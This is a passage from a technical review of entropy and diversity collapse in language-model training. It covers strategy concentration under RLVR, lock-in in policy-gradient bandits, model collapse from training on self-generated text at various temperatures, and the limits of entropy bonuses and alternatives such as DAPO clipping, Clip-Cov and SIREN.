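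They define a strategy by how much reinforcing one answer during training also reinforces another. The rule for shared weights in the previous section depends on the same effect between tokens. Answers belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and respond almost identically to updates on all the other answers. These strategies correspond fairly well to what a person would call methods. On MATH-500 problems, pairs of answers that used the same method reinforced each other much more than pairs that used different ones.

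Huang and colleagues prove two theorems about such strategies. First, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, as long as accuracy hasn't collapsed. Second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. They argue that training must eventually leave the model with too few strategies, and that accuracy then falls. The argument is suggestive, but the minimum applies to strategies across the whole test set and includes an unspecified constant, so a developer can't use it to predict when accuracy will drop.

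They therefore propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For a group of G answers it is

MEI = ‖v_1 + ... + v_G‖² / (‖v_1‖² + ... + ‖v_G‖²)

where v_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are all identical. In models that had not yet gone through RLVR, it rarely exceeded 1.013. During training it crossed that threshold well before accuracy fell. An exception was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where concentration on one strategy doesn't have to ruin accuracy. With only four possible answers, the second theorem's conditions don't hold.

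A common safeguard is to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Huang and colleagues prove that, for two standard kinds of penalty, any fixed penalty fails if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough, and runs with both penalties collapsed.

Their own remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, another language model writes four hints for each problem before training, each naming a different method, and the model being trained writes a group of answers for each hint. Second, a penalty slows any strategy that has grown faster than the others since training began. It applies a softmax to the four growth figures, then pushes each strategy down or up by the amount its softmax share is above or below one quarter. For example, if the log-probability of one strategy's correct answers has risen by 1 and the others haven't changed, the first strategy's share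 is 48% and the others have 17% each. The penalty has no effect if all four have grown equally.

On the 2026 AIME contest, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for the best other method. Adding the hints to GRPO without the penalty left its score at 43.3%, so the improvement depended on keeping the strategies in balance during training and not just on showing them to the model.

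This is good evidence that losing variety can be harmful, but not that noise causes the loss. In the proof, the noise averages out to zero, and one strategy becomes dominant because updates on the whole training set favour it. Many problems reinforce a general method, so it can displace a specialised method even on problems where both work. Repeating a run with different random seeds would help distinguish random drift from this kind of selection. Drift should make different strategies dominant in different runs, as in Lochab and colleagues' even start, while selection should keep favouring the same one.

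### Learners that commit too early

Noise can also lock a learner into a worse option. The best-understood cases are bandit learners that adjust a softmax by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. After each choice, the learner compares the reward with a baseline and makes the chosen option more likely if the reward was higher, or less likely if it was lower.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can affect whether a learner gets stuck on a bad choice. In one example, a good arm always pays 1 and a bad arm always pays 0. With a baseline of −1, even the bad arm's reward exceeds the baseline, so choosing either arm makes that arm more likely to be chosen again. They ran the natural policy gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner got stuck on the bad arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, in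 order from the smallest step size to the largest.

The mechanism is the same as in the softmax on counts. If q is the current probability of the arm chosen and α the step size, the natural gradient raises the log-odds of that arm by

α × (reward − baseline) / q

With α = 0.5 and an even start, the learner picks the bad arm first in half of all runs. The bad arm's probability then rises to 73%, and if the learner keeps choosing it, to 84%, 91%, 94% and so on. The good arm's probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, so the product of the bad arm's probabilities stays above zero. That product is 24%, which is the share of runs that never try the good arm.

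Plain policy gradient instead raises the log-odds by

α × (reward − baseline) × (1 − q)

so its steps shrink as the learner becomes more certain. While it keeps choosing the bad arm, the good arm's probability falls only about as fast as 1/(αt), where t is the number of steps. These chances add up without limit, like the exploration share of 1/t in the bandit section, so the good arm is certain to come up again eventually.

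With a high baseline, by contrast, most choices make themselves less likely, so the learner keeps trying other arms. Chung and colleagues found a three-arm problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the baseline that makes the updates least noisy can lead to lock-in on a worse arm. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and then choosing the second-best arm makes the learner more likely to choose it again. With a different baseline, the updates are noisier but the learner always reaches the best arm. Lock-in therefore depends on whether the noise pushes the learner towards its own past choices. Chung and colleagues also proved that the learner converges if it samples every arm often enough, regardless of its current policy.

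### Speed or certainty

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) generalizes these examples. It defines an algorithm's committal rate as the speed at which the algorithm commits to the actions it samples. The table compares plain policy gradient with two faster variants, first using the exact gradient and then using a gradient estimated from the sampled actions.

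| Method | Exact gradient | Gradient estimated from its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks as 1/t | Converges to the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can lock in on any action |
| Normalised policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can lock in on any action |

The methods that look best in theory are the ones that fail once sampling is introduced. Mei and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns only from its own choices can both reach the best action with certainty and converge faster than 1/t, so the faster ones sometimes fail. One way around this is to run several fast learners and keep the best. If each fails 22% of the time, five independent learners all fail in about one case in 2,000.

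The guarantee for plain policy gradient is only of convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of still being far from the best reward shrinks towards zero. Mei and colleagues assume that each action always gives the same reward, and they acknowledge that noisy rewards might change their conclusions. The guarantee also does not cover GRPO on a language model, which divides advantages by their standard deviation, clips its updates and changes weights that all tokens share. GRPO's baseline, the average reward of the group, is relatively safe because answers that score below average never get a positive advantage.

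### Slow escape from a bad corner

A learner that is certain to recover may still take too long. The exact gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, so the logit of a good action that has become rare hardly changes. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 in average reward and the learning rate is 0.1. Even with exact gradients, the better arm needs about 660 steps to climb from 10% to 50%, and about 51,000 to reach 50% from 0.1%. With three or more actions, the probability of a rare good action can fall for a while because the logit of a mediocre but common action grows faster.

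Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) proved in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that if a two-action learner makes n policy-gradient updates in the wrong direction, it needs at least n equal and opposite updates to undo them. They compare this with an update that directly raises the log-probability of the action with the highest estimated value. At a learning rate of 0.1, that update undoes 10,000 wrong steps in at most 78. But it needs value estimates for all the actions, including those the learner has stopped trying, and they consider it unsuitable for learning from sampled actions alone.

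Sampling noise can therefore both counteract and cause lock-in during training. A lucky draw can bring back a solution that the model had almost abandoned, giving it another chance to earn a reward. But training also shifts the weights toward the accidental proportions of each sample, which affects every later draw.

Sampling more answers per problem increases the useful noise without increasing the harmful kind. A solution with a 1% probability appears in 8% of groups of eight answers and 47% of groups of 64, and drift is eight times slower with the larger groups. A higher temperature also makes rare solutions appear more often, but in a group of eight, which of them the model learns from still depends largely on luck.

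## Does temperature matter when a model is trained on its own output?

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which of its own answers a model learns from. A simpler loop, which researchers call self-consuming training, has no reward. Developers train each model on text written by the previous one, for many generations. Some do this on purpose because human data are scarce or expensive, and others do it by accident when they collect web pages that earlier models wrote.

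Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting damage "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, successor models lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output has little in common with that data and often much less variety.

Two things can narrow the output. The first is finite sampling, which causes the drift described in the previous section. A phrase that comes up once per generation on average will be missing 37% of the time by chance, and the next model can't learn a phrase that isn't in its training data. The second is biased sampling, in which the text doesn't follow the model's own probabilities, usually because the temperature is below 1. Generating more text reduces the drift but not the bias.

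### A fixed temperature over many generations

To isolate the effect of temperature, suppose every model writes unlimited text and its successor learns the frequencies exactly. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / [p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + ...]

With two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by T in every generation. The table starts from a 60/40 split.

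| Temperature | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61 / 39 | 76 / 24 | 97 / 3 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 1.1 | 59 / 41 | 54 / 46 | 51.5 / 48.5 |

A fixed temperature other than 1 therefore creates its own feedback loop. A temperature below 1 locks the model into whichever option was most likely at the start, while a temperature above 1 leads to an even mix of options.

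An even mix is more harmful in a language model than in a system with two options, because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% and 50,000 wrong ones share the other 10% equally. At T = 1.1, the right token drops to 73% after one generation, 26% after three and 6% after five. The output soon turns into noise, so setting the temperature slightly high isn't a safe way to guard against it being slightly low.

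### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They prompted it with each 64-token stretch of the articles, had it generate the next 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the result. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations without any original text. By the end, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

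The damage was minor when a random 10% of the original text was kept in every generation. But these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not fully explain the difference.

They attribute collapse mainly to drift. But their language models used beam search, which favours the most probable text, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from drift and how much from bias.

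In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) varied the sampling bias of image generators. Their parameter λ is 1 for faithful sampling and 0 for producing only the most typical images. Generated faces lost both quality and variety within five generations with λ = 1, while with λ = 0.7 quality improved but variety fell faster. Handwritten digits were illegible after ten generations with λ = 1. With λ = 0.8 they stayed legible, but the models wrote each digit in practically one way.

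For a bell curve, λ equals the temperature. The curve's height at x is proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)), where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. Raising this to the power 1/T changes the variance to Tσ². Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero for every λ up to and including 1. At λ = 0.9, the expected variance halves in about seven generations, while at λ = 1 with 1,000 samples per generation, halving typically takes about 700. Chance alone would narrow the curve as fast as a temperature of 0.9 only if each generation learned from about 11 samples. Most real training sets are far larger, so bias should narrow common content much faster than chance does, though chance can still eliminate rare items.

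### Changing only how the model picks its tokens

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared sampling methods over nine generations of training on purely synthetic data. In the first generation, perplexity was 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. Variety is a score for how rarely a text repeats its own word sequences, and human text scores 89.

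| Sampling method | GPT-2 perplexity at end | GPT-2 variety | SmolLM2 perplexity at end | SmolLM2 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83 | 1 → 1 | 90 | 7 → 3 |
| T = 0.9 | 45 | 88 → 25 | 24 | 83 → 24 |
| 50 likeliest tokens only | 48 | 85 → 70 | 19 | 83 → 57 |
| Nucleus (95%) | 49 | 92 → 87 | 22 | 87 → 47 |
| T = 1 | 59 | 95 → 100 | 15 | 91 → 92 |

Both models lost about 70% of their variety at a temperature of 0.9 but kept it at 1. For SmolLM2, T = 1 was also the best setting by perplexity. For GPT-2 it was the worst of the random methods, and the high variety score is misleading because the text had become incoherent. The text's similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 on a 100-point scale. This is probably because GPT-2 gives too much probability to words that don't fit, and sampling at T = 1 passes these errors on to the next model. The loop then behaves as if its temperature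 were above 1. T = 1 is a balance point only for a model that learns its data accurately.

There is a simple argument for why faithful sampling shouldn't sharpen a model. If the model produces text y with probability p(y), training on that text pushes the weights in the direction ∇ ln p(y), and the average push is

sum of p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ (sum of p(y)) = ∇ 1 = 0

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) use this argument in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* to find out what does sharpen a model in practice. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers for five rounds, always sampling at T = 1. In the standard setup, they trained the model on each answer twice and used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens.

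| Setup | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard | 80% |
| Without dropping unlikely tokens | 86% |
| Each answer used once | 94% |
| Both changes | 100% |

The last row comes from a single run, but the result is what one would expect from the argument. Nucleus sampling creates its own loop. The sampler always picks a token whose probability is at least 95%, and this applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. A developer can therefore set the temperature to 1 and still be sampling almost greedily. In the standard setup, accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the narrowing.

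The random numbers also have to be new each time. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a much faster collapse to the seed, the number that determines which random draws a program makes. When a batch of prompts shares one seed, the popular text-generation program vLLM gives every prompt the same draws. These draws favor the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more likely, and reusing the seed in the next generation favors them again. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. It stayed at 95% when the shared seed changed every generation, and near 100% when every prompt had its own seed.

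Liu and Han found that separate seeds prevented this fast loss in all seven models that had suffered it. They also found signs of the same mistake in the released data of a published study of model collapse, where three quarters of the rows in one dataset were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They don't claim that the mistake explains the study's conclusions, but some reports of rapid collapse may result from a programming error. Even with separate seeds, three of their eight models became incoherent within three generations.

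### Keeping the old text

So far each generation's text has replaced the last. If developers instead add each generation's text to the existing training set, the set at T = 1 behaves like Pólya's urn, whose shares soon settle. At T = 0.9, the slope at the even mix is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so one option still takes over, but extremely slowly. If every generation adds as much text as the original set contained, the 60/40 split reaches only 62/38 after ten generations. Reaching 76/24 takes roughly 20,000 generations, compared with ten under replacement.

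In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier training data, the error on real stories kept rising, and it rose faster at T = 0.3 than at T = 1. When the new stories were added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell at both temperatures.

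They also proved that for linear models, accumulating data across generations keeps the error bounded. The i-th generation adds an error proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65. If developers discard the old data but make each new dataset larger in proportion to i, the added errors shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) likewise prove that when estimation is unbiased, the sample size must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse.

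*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse is arbitrarily fast.

Bias is a more practical concern. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) sampled at T = 0.7 from a toy system with ten states and let the data accumulate for 5,000 generations. The learned system kept drifting towards fixed, predictable sequences. In a small language model trained on novels, the error grew about 90 times as fast at T = 0.7 as at T = 1. These results are consistent with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ran far fewer generations, because the urn calculation predicts little harm at first and lock-in much later.

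Benati and colleagues tried to offset the low temperature with a high one. Alongside its normal training, the model learned from samples it drew at a temperature above 1. In the toy system, this stopped the drift but left the system more random than the original. In GPT-2, with training text sampled at T = 0.8, it only slowed the damage. After 15 generations, perplexity was about 980 instead of 1,960, and a model with either score is useless. The right high temperature also differs between models, and the researchers had to find it by trial and error.

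### Fresh text and outside checks

Adding new human text in every generation is a stronger brake than keeping old text, because the new text's share of the training data doesn't shrink. Suppose a fraction f of each generation's data is new human text with the original 60/40 split, and the rest is sampled from the previous model at temperature T. The table gives the split at which the loop stabilizes.

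| Fresh share | T = 0.9 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 10% | 81 / 19 | 94 / 6 |
| 20% | 67 / 33 | 87 / 13 |
| 50% | 61 / 39 | 66 / 34 |

At T = 1, any share of fresh data brings the split back to 60/40, even after complete lock-in, because the gap shrinks by the fraction f in every generation. Without fresh data, sampling at T = 1 can only preserve the split a model already has. A higher temperature can bring back an unlikely option, but it brings back errors just as readily. Correcting the split therefore depends mainly on fresh data, and the temperature determines how much is needed.

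Alemohammad and colleagues found the same pattern in image models. With fresh real data in every generation, the end state depended on λ and the amounts of real and synthetic data, but no longer on the first model. In their bell-curve simulations, moderate amounts of synthetic data even helped, because they carried over information from earlier real samples. With stronger bias, less synthetic data was enough to do harm.

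An earlier study, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), concluded that fresh data only slows the loss of variety. Variety fell by about 36% with 1% fresh data or none, and more slowly with larger shares. But variety also declines slowly for many generations in a loop that is settling at a lower level, so these results don't rule out a stable end state.

Developers who collect text from the web may not know which of it was written by people. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector of AI text and used its scores to pick human-looking texts more often. In loops with equal amounts of human and synthetic text, this prevented collapse and produced better models than training on the human text alone. However, the detector's accuracy dropped from about 95% to 86% on unfamiliar kinds of text. Human writing may also become less independent of model output as people read more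 AI text.

A verifier, such as a program that checks answers, can also bring in outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression. According to Sumit and colleagues, it finds that filtering brings early gains, which level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. A flawed verifier pulls the models towards its own errors.

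A model's confidence in its own answers is a poor basis for choosing which ones to train on. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, the model retained 83% of its entropy per round, compared with 88% when they kept a random half. This was a single run, but the result makes sense because choosing the most confident answers has much the same effect as lowering the temperature.

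Randomness is useful when there is a good filter. *CoT-Factory* (2026) had a model write the missing reasoning behind AI agents' recorded actions, checked the reasoning for quality, and trained other models on it. This tested one generation of training rather than a loop. At temperature zero, only 67% of cases had an acceptable version among eight attempts, because the attempts repeated the same mistakes. At T = 0.3 and above, most cases passed, yet raising the temperature further improved the trained models by 6.7 points on an agent benchmark, probably because they saw a wider range of correct reasoning.

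### How likely is collapse in practice?

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which a measure of error in generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the images had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as collapse avoided because the error had stopped growing. Both are accurate, but a developer would care about the doubling. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

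Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data after every generation. Real developers keep it, add to it and try to improve its quality. This is a convincing case against a sudden, general failure of future models, but it is less reassuring about slow narrowing because, as Benati and colleagues point out, people almost never generate text at a temperature of exactly 1.

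Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare content seriously, and a low temperature does the most damage there. If one of two ways of saying something has a probability of 1%, replacing the training data with the model's output once at T = 0.7 cuts it to 0.14%, and doing so again cuts it to less than 0.01%. The average error on ordinary text would hardly change, so developers have to test for rare content specifically to notice the loss.

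## Do entropy bonuses and their replacements prevent entropy collapse?

A developer who trains a model on its own text controls its randomness mainly through the temperature. Reinforcement learning allows more direct control because the objective can include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more choices. This works well in games and robot control, but in language models a fixed bonus is usually either too weak to stop entropy collapse or so strong that the output becomes gibberish. Methods that measure entropy during training and adjust how strongly they encourage it can keep entropy fairly steady, though they have raised test scores less reliably.

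### Why the bonus works in games

With an entropy bonus, training maximises

expected reward + λ × H

where H is the policy's entropy and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the bonus. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces the idea to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. It later became a standard part of algorithms for games and robots, such as A3C (2016) and soft actor-critic (2018), and researchers call the general approach maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

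For a single choice between options with average rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the best policy under this objective is

p_i = exp(r_i/λ) / [exp(r_1/λ) + exp(r_2/λ) + ...]

This is a softmax with the rewards as scores and λ as the temperature. Because rewards are bounded, like the shares in the urn, every option keeps some minimum probability. Two equally good options get equal probabilities. Without the bonus, any split between them is optimal, so chance can eliminate one.

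How much this protection reduces reward depends on the number of options. Suppose one option has a reward of 1, all the others have 0, and λ is 0.1.

| Number of options | Probability of the right one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 150,000 | 13% |

An Atari game has about ten actions, and the player can usually continue after a random move. A language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, only a few of which make sense at any point. Developers therefore use much smaller entropy bonus coefficients for language models, often around 0.001, but the length of the answers creates another problem.

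### How a small leak spoils a long answer

The bonus rewards any spread of probability, and there are far more nonsensical tokens to spread it over than sensible ones. If a model is certain of its next token, the entropy is zero. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises the entropy to 0.06. Spreading the same 1% over 150,000 tokens raises it to 0.18, which makes the bonus three times as large, even though nearly all of those tokens would be wrong. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million.

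Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TRE* that if a share ε of the probability leaks to invalid tokens at every position, an answer of n tokens contains no invalid tokens with probability (1 − ε)^n.

| Leak per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |

A 0.1% leak would be hard to notice in a single sentence, but it leaves hardly any 5,000-token answers clean. The formula overstates the damage if a model can recover from a stray token, as reasoning models sometimes do when they recheck their work. At least some of these errors will still spread, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

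Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different limits on answer length. On competition maths with a limit of 512 tokens, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. At limits of 4,096 tokens and more, every coefficient they tried reduced it. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, mild bonuses helped at 32 tokens, but even the mildest no longer helped at 512, where a coefficient of 0.01 cut accuracy from 64.12% to almost zero. The model is small, and a tighter limit also cuts off more answers, but the pattern fits the calculation well.

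Shen's theory points the same way. For an answer of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens with m best answers, his upper bound on the lost reward includes the term

λ × n × ln(V / m^(1/n))

With one best answer and λ = 0.001, this term is 0.23 for a game with ten actions and 100 moves, but 11.9 for a language model with 150,000 tokens and 1,000-token answers. If the reward is at most 1, a bound of 11.9 guarantees nothing. Having more correct answers hardly helps, since three acceptable tokens at every position would lower the term only to 10.8. The bonus could still work without a useful guarantee, but in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that it helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and made no difference when only one or five were.

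He also proves that the gradient of the reward can't exceed twice the policy's total entropy over an answer. A model whose entropy has collapsed therefore almost stops learning, even if it has settled on a poor answer, so training without protection against collapse has its own drawback.

### When entropy explodes

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and saw its entropy explode at step 40. The model then sampled its first token almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and its text was mostly meaningless. Nearly all positions had high entropy, whereas before training only a few did, typically at words such as "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion.

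A rough calculation suggests why a fivefold difference in λ can matter so much. Suppose that at each position one token keeps the answer on course, with a chance p of eventual success, and every other token ruins it. By the softmax rule above, the wrong tokens together have about 150,000 × exp(−p/λ) times the probability of the right one. With λ = 0.005 and p = 10%, the chance of a wrong token is 0.03% at each position. Over 1,000 tokens, this lowers the chance of success to about 7%, which raises the chance of a wrong token to about 6% per position, and after that almost no answer succeeds. With λ = 0.001, the chance of a wrong token is negligible from the start. The explosion is a self-reinforcing loop of its own, because noise makes success rarer, which reduces the penalty for each wrong token. The calculation treats all positions alike and leaves out how fast training moves, so it can't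 predict the step at which an explosion will happen.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for documents. Without an entropy bonus, the model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers in each group became so similar that they earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. Two further versions added a bonus. A small coefficient didn't stop the collapse, a large one turned the output into noise, and Verma found no fixed value in between that kept entropy stable.

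The covariance rule from the section on reinforcement learning explains why. With a bonus, one natural-gradient step changes the entropy of a choice by

ΔH ≈ −η [Cov(ln p, A) − λ Var(ln p)]

The variance is never negative, so a positive λ always pushes entropy up. The bonus offsets the reward's effect on entropy only when λ equals the covariance divided by the variance. In the earlier example, with tokens at 80%, 15% and 5%, the variance is 0.65. If the first token is correct, the λ that keeps entropy steady is 0.48. If the second or third is correct, entropy would rise even without a bonus. Real coefficients are much smaller because a single token rarely decides whether an answer is correct. The λ needed to keep entropy steady therefore depends on which tokens earn rewards, which changes as the model learns.

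A small fixed bonus can still reduce entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found less collapse with a coefficient of 0.001 than with none, and even less with 0.002. But Shen saw entropy stay stable under a constant coefficient and then swing wildly after step 200, so a value that works early in training may not work later.

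### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

One fix is Shen's method, AEnt, which calculates entropy over only the model's most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The model then gets no bonus for moving probability to the excluded tokens, which are mostly nonsense. In Shen's artificial problem, this clamped bonus helped even when very few actions were optimal.

*TRE* takes the same approach with much smaller sets. One version counts only the two most likely tokens, and the other counts the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%. The second version gives no bonus where a single token has 99%, which protects the many places where the text has only one sensible continuation. Both versions did better than an ordinary bonus on maths, Countdown and training for helpful and harmless replies.

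SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, also limits where in an answer the bonus applies. It selects the positions with the highest entropy in each answer, since these are more likely to be real choices between ways to continue. It also replaces the instruction to maximise entropy with a penalty,

(H − H_start)²

where H_start is the entropy of the selected positions at the first training step. The penalty is zero at the starting level and grows in both directions, so it discourages explosion as well as collapse.

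These repairs use the model's own ranking of tokens to decide which ones are plausible. That is reasonable after extensive pretraining, but the bonus does not help a correct token that the model ranks too low. The size of the plausible set determines how unusual a solution the bonus can protect.

### A higher limit for rare tokens

Changing the clipping limits can protect entropy without a bonus, since the usual upper limit of 20% on the relative increase in a token's probability mainly holds back rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raises this limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A correct token that starts at a probability of 1% and gains the maximum every time then passes 50% after 16 batches instead of 22. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, so raising the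 limit does affect less likely tokens.

DAPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME contest to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. When the researchers added their changes one at a time, the higher clipping limit accounted for only two of the 20 points, just over half a problem on the 30-problem contest. Eight points came from the last change, which replaces problems whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

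The effect on entropy is larger but hard to predict. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. More updates per batch then made it rise faster, just as they made it fall faster under the usual limits. In Verma's search agent, the same limit only delayed the collapse. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy collapse under DAPO until they fixed the rounding errors described earlier, and in some runs with a larger model entropy rose out of control. Like a fixed bonus, the 28% limit pushes entropy up by an amount that depends on the rest of the training setup, and it does not adjust once entropy has risen far enough.

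### Restraining the updates that cost the most entropy

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the tokens that do most to lower entropy. They give each token i in a batch a score

c_i = (ln p_i − average of ln p) × (A_i − average of A)

which is high for likely tokens in good answers and unlikely tokens in bad ones. According to the formulas in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov picks a few tokens at random from those with scores in a set range and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens but adds a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those that produced the answer. In the settings that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists, the penalty applies to just 0.02% of tokens, or 200 in a million.

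Such a small number of tokens can matter because the scores are very uneven, at least in wrong answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods and found that the top 1% of tokens accounted for at least 70% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but at most 18% in correct ones.

Both methods have a weakness in that the averages in the formula mix tokens from different positions. A token with a probability of 30% may be the most likely choice at one position and far behind the top choice at another, so its effect on entropy differs. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, measured how well the covariance estimate predicted the actual change in entropy at individual positions. The rank correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for an estimate that takes account of the entropy at each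 position. The covariance rule itself seems sound, since Yu and colleagues correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals when they calculated the covariance separately at each position, over the full vocabulary.

Clip-Cov was nevertheless the method that finally worked for Verma's search agent. The run combined it with an upper clipping limit of 28% and used no entropy bonus. Entropy swung up and down at first, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750. Even 0.64 is more than three times the entropy at which the unprotected run began, so this setup raised the model's randomness above its original level. Verma notes that Clip-Cov doesn't hold entropy at a chosen level. In a later run that used it, answer length collapsed after promising early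 results.

Yu and colleagues report a much worse failure in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov. At step 3,600 the model solved 60.8% of MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Only 400 steps later it solved 0.2%, and its score never recovered. Its answers now ran to the maximum length, and the share that gave a final result in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly all answers are wrong, most advantages are zero, so the model has almost nothing to learn from and Clip-Cov has almost no covariance to act on. This was a single run, and Clip-Cov had the best average score of the six methods with the 3-billion-parameter model. But the failure shows that Clip-Cov can't push a model out of a bad state, because it can only leave updates out.

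Other methods change the weight of whole groups of tokens. Hao and colleagues found that training only on correct answers made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong ones kept it high, so giving correct answers less weight slows the collapse. Some researchers instead give larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain, but in tests by Hao and colleagues, two such methods made entropy fall faster than plain GRPO. Uncertain positions have the most entropy to lose, and a larger advantage makes each update bigger regardless of its direction.

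### Raising the temperature during training

A developer can also sample the training answers at a higher temperature. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature sampling alongside entropy bonuses as a way to explore. The usual temperature is 1, which the *TRE* experiments and those of Yu and Hu and their colleagues all used.

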